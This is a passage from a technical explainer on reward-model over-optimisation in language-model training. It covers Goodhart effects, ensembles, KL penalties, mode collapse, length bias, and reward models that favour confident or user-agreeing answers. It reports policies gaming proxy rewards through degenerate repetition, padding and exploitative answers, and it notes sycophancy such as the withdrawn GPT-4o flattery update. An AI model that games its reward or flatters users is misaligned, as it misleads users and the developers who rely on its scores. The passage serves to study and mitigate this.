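More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for a single pass and 0.693 for guessing. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. The threshold may be specific to this set-up, since the researchers mention other internal findings that partly contradict it.

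A policy of 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy noticeably faster than one of 1.2 billion. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about larger policies.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same α and β. The total gain is then

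k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, this adds βd log k. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that the distances of the rounds add up. The formula must fail for very large k, since the gain can't grow without limit.

The researchers could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) addressed this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by repeating the study at a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest training set contained 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples.

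Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any one prompt. The data reveal nothing about the other answers, so even perfect use of the data can't beat picking the best of about 2pM draws. A separate argument limits the gain from moving K nats. Together they give

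gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

If p is 1 per cent, the gain can be at most 4.2 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7 with 3 million. The limit on K also explains why gold reward at first grows roughly in proportion to √KL. However, the bound only limits the gain, and does not by itself imply that gold reward will fall.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward was almost linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. Aouad and colleagues approximated the result of reinforcement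 learning by reweighting a fixed set of sampled answers, without training a policy.

### Why the score exaggerates, and why quality falls

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from selection alone. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, which is called the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to best-of-n, where the answer with the highest proxy score tends to be one that the proxy has overrated.

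Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of the ways in which Goodhart's law can operate. It is the bell-curve case from the first section, with the proxy score equal to the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. If both average zero, the average gold reward among answers with proxy score s is

s × Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of error can't make quality fall. Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or cause.

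The researchers attribute most of the fall to what the same classification calls extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, but optimisation leads to answers unlike any in its training data. In other experiments, for example, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as the loss from selection, and β as reflecting failures on unfamiliar text. This interpretation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

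In an extreme example, Yang and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy of 70 million parameters and checked it with a gold model of 7 billion. After a few thousand training steps, the gold reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. When prompted for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy produced text like "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The two models use separate scales, so the eight-point gap is not meaningful in itself. But the proxy's high score for such text reflects a systematic error, not just random noise, because training could find the same mistake repeatedly.

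The classification also covers cases where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and they warned that their formulas might break down for systems that can.

### Other shapes of the curve

A proxy can be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every text by the same amount. It ranks texts exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n always picks the text with the highest true reward. The harm depends on whether the errors favour bad texts over good ones, and where among the high scores they do so.

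Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last case can occur when a proxy overrates many mediocre texts but ranks excellent ones highest.

A small defect near the top of a proxy's scale is enough to make text quality fall. Suppose a proxy is right about 95 per cent of texts but gives its highest scores to the other 5 per cent, which are bad. It would look excellent in a test on random texts, since a single sample is bad only 5 per cent of the time. But the highest-scoring of 14 samples is bad 51 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 is bad 92 per cent of the time.

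Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post by reversing the proxy's ranking among the top scorers. They then used a softer form of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but not always the highest. With errors in only the top 5 per cent, the tuned rule achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. Tuning requires true scores for a sample of texts, so the method still depends on an independent measure of quality. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

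They also present a theorem that the true-quality curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. The theorem is too general, so developers can't stop at the first peak and be sure that nothing better lies beyond it. Suppose a text is either good (1) or bad (0), and the good ones are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1 per cent. Average quality is then 0.30 for one sample, 0.39 for the best of 2, 0.03 for the best of 25 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if quality, plotted against the proxy's ranking, itself turns at most once.

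### Ensembles of reward models

If a reward model's errors are accidental, combining several models might reduce them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five proxies on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and combined their scores in three ways: the mean; the lowest score, so that a text scored well only if all five scores were high; and the mean minus a penalty for differences among the scores. They also ran versions with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled, to imitate disagreement among people.

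In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 75 per cent over a single proxy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the scores did. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

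The 75 per cent figure overstates the improvement. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison of final answers, the ensembles' answers had the higher gold reward only about 58 per cent of the time. Much of the gain in the average must therefore come from a minority of prompts where the single proxy did badly, or from small baseline values that make percentages large.

Yang and colleagues tried a related method that estimates how uncertain a single reward model is about each text and lowers the text's score accordingly. The method reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, and they could also combine it with an ensemble.

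All these methods depend on the proxies making different mistakes. If the gold reward and each proxy's error both have a variance of 1, the variance formula implies that half of the apparent gain with one proxy is real. Averaging five proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2, and 83 per cent of the gain is real. But if half of each proxy's error variance is shared by all five, the average still has an error variance of 0.6, and only 63 per cent of the gain is real. Adding more proxies could not raise that share above 67 per cent.

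*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point more generally. With n proxies whose errors cancel on average, the gap in gold reward between the trained policy and the ideally trained one shrinks as 1/√n. If the proxies share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that scores best on their biased average.

Real reward models share biases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used comparisons labelled by people and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. It examined several exploits that the ensembles failed to prevent. The study included ensembles whose members differed in their original language-model training, and ensembles that take less compute to build because their members differ only in the final stage of training.

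*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit for a group of language models acting as evaluators. The researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems with known answers, using only the evaluators' combined verdict as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, and the reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. Because the answers were known, the researchers could measure accuracy without a gold model.

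### The gold reward is also a model

Stiennon and colleagues' comparison with people supports the general pattern of improvement followed by decline, but the exact formulas and the effects of model size rest on gold models alone. A gold model does not account for disagreement among raters, although the repetitions with noisy labels suggest that this matters little for the overall pattern. Aouad and colleagues, for example, still found steeply diminishing returns when about a third of their labels were reversed. Gao and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the proxy and the gold model are both reward models and may be more alike than a proxy and a person. Any mistake they share counts as quality in these experiments.

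One of their examples shows how this can happen. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, as one would expect from over-optimisation. But the best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, and it scored 0.55, higher than the right answer.

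In a similar case from the ensemble experiments, Coste and colleagues asked their policies which airport was closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single proxy named Seattle-Tacoma and then repeated that it was "a major hub for a variety of airlines". The policies trained with the two cautious ensembles avoided this repetition, and the researchers judged their answers strong. But one answer placed Seattle-Tacoma about 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles south of the city centre.

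## What a KL penalty does and does not guarantee

Developers usually try to limit over-optimisation with the KL penalty from the first section. (Here β is the penalty's coefficient, not Gao and colleagues' fitted constant.) Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy near texts that the reward model can judge and to deter collapse onto a single kind of answer. However, the penalty is as large for an improvement as for a harmful change of the same size.

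### The best possible policy under the penalty

We can work out exactly which policy earns the highest penalised reward. For a single prompt, the average penalised reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the sums run over all possible texts y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would form a probability distribution if they added up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives one:

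π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the previous line leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is the KL divergence of the policy from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, π* is the best policy, and its penalised reward is β log Z. The reference model, the reward and β therefore determine this policy before training begins.

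*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of text y. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Halving β squares the evidence factor, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

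On this reading, training may fail to reach π*, or π* may itself be a bad target. A better algorithm helps only with the first problem. If the reward model overrates a text, the evidence is wrong, and even a perfect update will reproduce that error in the policy.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a good one, a padded one, and an exploitative one that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 6, but their true values are 1, 0.8 and −1.

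With β = 1, the three products are 0.50 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.49 × e² = 3.62 and 0.01 × e⁶ = 4.03. They add up to 9.01, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the third column of numbers below.

| | Reference model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Padded answer | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Exploitative answer | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.982 |
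| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 1.44 | 4.44 |
| Expected reward | 1.54 | 1.69 | 3.64 | 5.92 |
| Penalised reward | 1.54 | 1.61 | 2.20 | 3.71 |
| True value | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.97 |

At β = 1, almost all of the true value has gone, but the training statistics look healthy. Expected reward has more than doubled, the penalised reward has risen from 1.54 to 2.20, and the policy has moved only 1.44 nats. In Bayesian terms, the prior favoured the good answer over the exploitative one by 50 to 1, but the false evidence favoured the exploitative answer by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The updated odds are therefore about 3 to 1 for the exploitative answer.

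No value of β makes this policy better than the reference model. The padded answer earns more reward than the good one but has lower true value, so training lowers the policy's true value, and a stronger penalty only makes the drop smaller.

The result can also be very sensitive to β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that two answers are equally likely in the optimum when the gap between their rewards equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. The exploitative answer therefore overtakes the good one when β falls below 5/log 50 = 1.28, and overtakes the padded one when β falls below 4/log 49 = 1.03. Lowering β from 1.5 to 1 raises the exploitative answer's share from 16 to 45 per cent.

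### When the penalty protects quality

The penalty works better when the reward is right about common answers and wrong only about very rare ones. Suppose the second answer is a real improvement with a true value of 2, and the exploitative answer has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000. The other two answers split the remaining probability equally, apart from rounding, and the rewards are unchanged.

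The true value starts at 1.50. With β = 1 it rises to 1.71, because the improved answer reaches a probability of 0.73 while the exploitative one stays below 0.01. With β = 0.5 it falls to 0.89, and with no penalty it would end at −1. Here the choice of β determines whether training makes the model better or worse, but the expected reward keeps rising as β falls from 1 to 0, so it doesn't show where to stop lowering β.

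If true value has a fixed range, Pinsker's inequality also implies that its average can't change by more than that range times √(KL/2). In the first example the range is 2, so at β = 4 the true value could fall by at most 0.20, and it fell by 0.05. At 2 nats, however, the limit equals the full range and guarantees nothing, and even choosing the best of 20 samples produces a KL above 2 nats.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the penalty helps, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier in training. But at any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early.

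Early stopping is useful if it happens near the peak of the gold reward, but it doesn't raise the peak, and neither did the penalty. The penalised policies reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, which only widened the gap between proxy and gold. The other experiments therefore set the penalty to zero.

They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for a training run. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version of itself. This built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. In other work, Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation with their ensembles, but a penalty did not stop reward hacking in an experiment with a language-model judge, described in a later section.

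### A measure of distance, not of harm

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of texts, not on what the texts mean. Suppose a policy begins every answer with a harmless greeting that the reference model used once in 1,000 answers, and changes nothing else. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If another policy instead gives dangerous medical advice in 5 per cent of its answers, up from 0.1 per cent in the reference model, and nothing else changes, its divergence is only about 0.15 nats.

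Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and increase KL only slightly. A KL target therefore limits the total change but not the most harmful part of it.

The penalty does discourage some exploits. A long string of nonsense tokens may be so improbable under the reference model that producing it even occasionally adds many nats to the KL divergence. Fluent exploits, such as padding or an unnecessary plea for advice, add much less because the reference model already produces such text sometimes.

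### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of reward error, a small KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about the reward. They too treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, X, and consider how quickly the probability of an error above x falls as x grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 is heavy-tailed.

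The proof constructs a policy that leaves the probability of nearly all texts almost unchanged and slightly raises the probability of those with enormous errors. For the 1/x³ distribution, raising the total probability of errors above 1,000 to 1 per cent increases the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above one million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average error by about 15, but with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

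With a light-tailed error, the same method can't raise the average error by a large amount while keeping the KL divergence small. If P(X > x) = e^(−x), both versions raise the average error by about 10 and have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence is as close to zero as you like. This result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can't be noticeably better than it, however high its reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The derivation of the optimum also fails for these rewards because Z is infinite for every β, so no penalty of this form is strong enough.

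The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing under the usual objective, which might still allow true value to rise. A model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and are not strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if the rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

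They also prove that, under some conditions, a weaker penalty eventually leads to better text, however large the typical error is. If error and true value are light-tailed and independent, true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The scores of random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, but the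 search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and the models were small by current standards.

If errors in reward models are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors depend on quality. In an example adapted from theirs, true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exactly right for very good and very bad texts, but the rewards for texts with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a reward above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from one of the mediocre texts as from an excellent one, so selecting for even higher rewards can't raise the average true value above 1.

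In the three-answer example, the dependence is worse because the largest error is on the worst answer. With β = 1, capping the reward at 2 would reduce the exploitative answer's probability to 1.5 per cent, and true value would fall to 0.83 instead of 0.02. A cap also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, since a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. But developers have to know where to set it, because a cap that is too low removes the incentive to improve a good text further, and one that is too high leaves the exploit in place.

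### Why maximising a score removes variety

The penalty's other purpose is to preserve variety. Without it, a policy can maximise its average reward by always producing the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it can happen even when the reward has no errors. They add that variety matters even in translation and summarisation, where people may want only one good answer, because the spread of a model's answers helps show how uncertain it is.

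According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), as a run collapses, reward improves, KL divergence stabilises and each text does well on the usual metrics. Standard training measurements miss the collapse because they don't compare texts with one another.

The penalty pushes against collapse, as this identity shows:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more texts. The second term favours texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference model could produce. This is true, but the protection is weak. With β = 0.5 in the three-answer example, the good answer has a probability of 0.002, so a user would receive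 it about once in 450 attempts.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings make the optimal policy itself narrow. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is exp(reward gap / β). With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a text whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Any small quirk of the reward model would then determine which text the policy writes.

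When two texts have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. A rare correct answer therefore stays less likely than a common one with the same reward. In a test of this, a small language model had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, in all but one run the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was more likely at the start.

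The optimum can't fully explain this result, because runs that settled on 2 reversed the original ratio instead of keeping it. The training process must also have contributed. Suppose answers A and B both receive a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while wrong answers receive 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are equally far above average. But the policy draws A three times as often, so A receives three times as much reinforcement and its lead grows. An answer that gains an early lead by chance can benefit in the same way. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports this pattern in reasoning tasks, where training concentrates probability on the first high-reward solution found.

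A model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, in that case, a small β favours a narrow policy. Suppose one available policy is varied, 98 per cent correct and 1 nat from the reference model, while another is repetitive, 99 per cent correct and 6 nats away. With β = 0.001, their penalised rewards are 0.979 and 0.984, so the repetitive policy scores higher.

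### What measurements of variety found

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of output diversity before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version and measured how much the wording and meaning varied.

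GPT-4 rated the reinforcement-learned model's summaries as better, but its summaries of the same post varied much less. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same kind of reward model did not reduce variety across posts, so the reward model alone can't explain that loss. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no clear difference.

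When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the quality of the summaries and the variety for each post both fell. This conflicts with the usual case for the penalty, because in theory a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the more varied reference model. But the formula describes the ideal end point, and a real training run may stop somewhere else.

In later work, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found highly similar outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes, and Wright and colleagues (2026) found language models less varied than a basic web search. Both are cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Such comparisons don't show which stage of training reduces variety, so Karouzos and colleagues followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks.

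The "Think" version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. The "Instruct" version received further training on examples from more sources. Both were then trained with DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

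| Version | Training on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

On average, reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety, even though the Think and Instruct versions went through it without any KL penalty. Much of the loss happened earlier, and a KL penalty can't reverse it because the penalty ties the policy to a reference model that is already narrow. The effect varied widely between tasks, though. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37 per cent of the original variety from the Instruct version. These runs mostly used rewards that a program could check, so they may be weak evidence about training on a learned model of taste.

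The story results show that quality scores can rise while variety falls. A language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time. But by one measure, 16 stories from the original model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from either trained version contained about 2.6. The Think version told similar stories in different words, as its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring wording alone would therefore have missed the loss of variety.

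Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by comparing only the correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38 per cent did. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. A model that gives ten different answers, two of them usable, offers less choice than one that gives four different usable answers. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that, by this measure, preference-tuned models are more varied than the others, even though their wording and sentence structure vary less.

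The harm from narrowing is easier to measure on tasks that allow several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed when given many. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With eight attempts per problem, it will almost certainly solve them all. If training makes it solve seven of the problems every time and the other three never, its single-attempt score rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but its score with eight attempts is also 70 per cent.

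### Changing the penalty or the reward

Researchers disagree about how to prevent the loss. The usual penalty averages the log ratio over the policy's texts, which makes it a "reverse" KL divergence. A "forward" KL divergence averages over the reference model's texts and becomes large if the policy makes any of them very improbable. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the reverse form and uses an approximation of the forward form to train the policy towards a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match a varied target with either form, so the shape of the target matters more. Their argument is weaker if the model can't represent the target, which is the case *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers.

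*SAGE*, a method for training models to reason, is based on the observation that the KL penalty can concentrate learning on already dominant strategies, but that models trained without it may exploit flaws in the reward. The method therefore keeps the penalty and changes the distribution it ties the policy to.

Other methods change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The policy then tends to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward.

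GX-Chen and colleagues instead give extra reward to texts that score above a threshold but are rare under the reference model, just enough that an optimal model would produce all texts above the threshold with equal probability. When they trained a small chat model this way on open-ended questions, the number of meaningfully distinct answers rose from 4.01 in the original model to as much as 4.62, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored the new answers higher. But another measure of diversity, based on similarity of meaning, was still below the original model's level.

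This method relies on the reward to identify good texts. In the three-answer example, with β = 1 and a threshold of 2, the padded and exploitative answers would each have a probability of 0.42, and the good answer would have 0.16.

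## Why an accurate reward model can still teach bad habits

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of text pairs that it ranks in the same order as the labels do:

accuracy = share of pairs with r(x, preferred) > r(x, rejected)

A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better of two texts higher, so guessing gives 50 per cent. A correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 points or 5, and whatever the reason for the ranking.

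Measured accuracy also depends on where the texts come from. Most tests use pairs of texts from people or a mix of other models, and researchers call accuracy on these pairs off-policy accuracy. On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs from the policy itself, whose texts the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. It can change during training because the policy's texts change.

### A word counter that is 70 per cent accurate

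Suppose labellers preferred the longer text in 70 of 100 pairs, perhaps because it tended to contain more useful detail. A scorer that only counts words would then be 70 per cent accurate, about the same as many real reward models.

Training on these pairs pushes a reward model towards the same shortcut. If the model can detect only which text is longer, it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring that text 0.85 points higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. The longer text was better in 70 per cent of the pairs, but the reward model scores it higher every time, even when the extra words are padding. If the reference model is equally likely to write an answer with or without padding, and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is nearly 5,000 times as likely to write the padded version.

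Once the policy pads everything it writes, differences in length may be unrelated to quality, and the word counter's accuracy on the policy's own text falls to about 50 per cent. Its accuracy on the original 100 pairs is still 70 per cent.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in three real datasets. WebGPT has long answers that people compared, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with machine-generated preferences. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

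| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer text | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

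The last row shows how rewards changed with training among texts of similar length, grouped into bins 20 tokens wide. On WebGPT, these rewards barely rose. The Stack answers were already near the length limit, so they had less room to get longer.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for policies trained with the learned reward models.

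Training towards a length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because the annotators did not simply prefer longer ones. When the researchers instead drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT and RLCD answers were even longer but won only 48 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the length. Removing the penalty did lower the win rates on both datasets.

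In one case, a less accurate reward model produced a better policy. Removing pairs from the Stack data until the preferred answers were no longer systematically longer lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70 to 61.9 per cent. The policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 per cent of the time. Balancing the data this way worked less well on other datasets. On WebGPT the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly fell.

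High average accuracy can also hide a length bias. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. The model also scored a reference summary above a copy with the people's roles reversed 97.2 per cent of the time. But when the edits shortened a summary, the model favoured the improved version much less often than people did.

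Their policy learned to write longer summaries, but length explained only part of its success. When length was controlled for, labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, down about 5 points. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size without reinforcement learning.

### Biases in current reward models

Developers have since built reward models meant to ignore length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them recent and close to the state of the art. On a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer to each problem with a right answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the right answer, which had about 477 words instead of 171.

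The oldest reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at normal length, but usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the right answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Hedging also lowered the scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one stated without doubt. Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

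Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took questions each model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, and the one that topped the main accuracy benchmark did so 31 per cent of the time. Excessive agreement can also reach the public. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

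Formatting is another source of bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures how paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", affect reward scores. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical a text is of a particular language model's style. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

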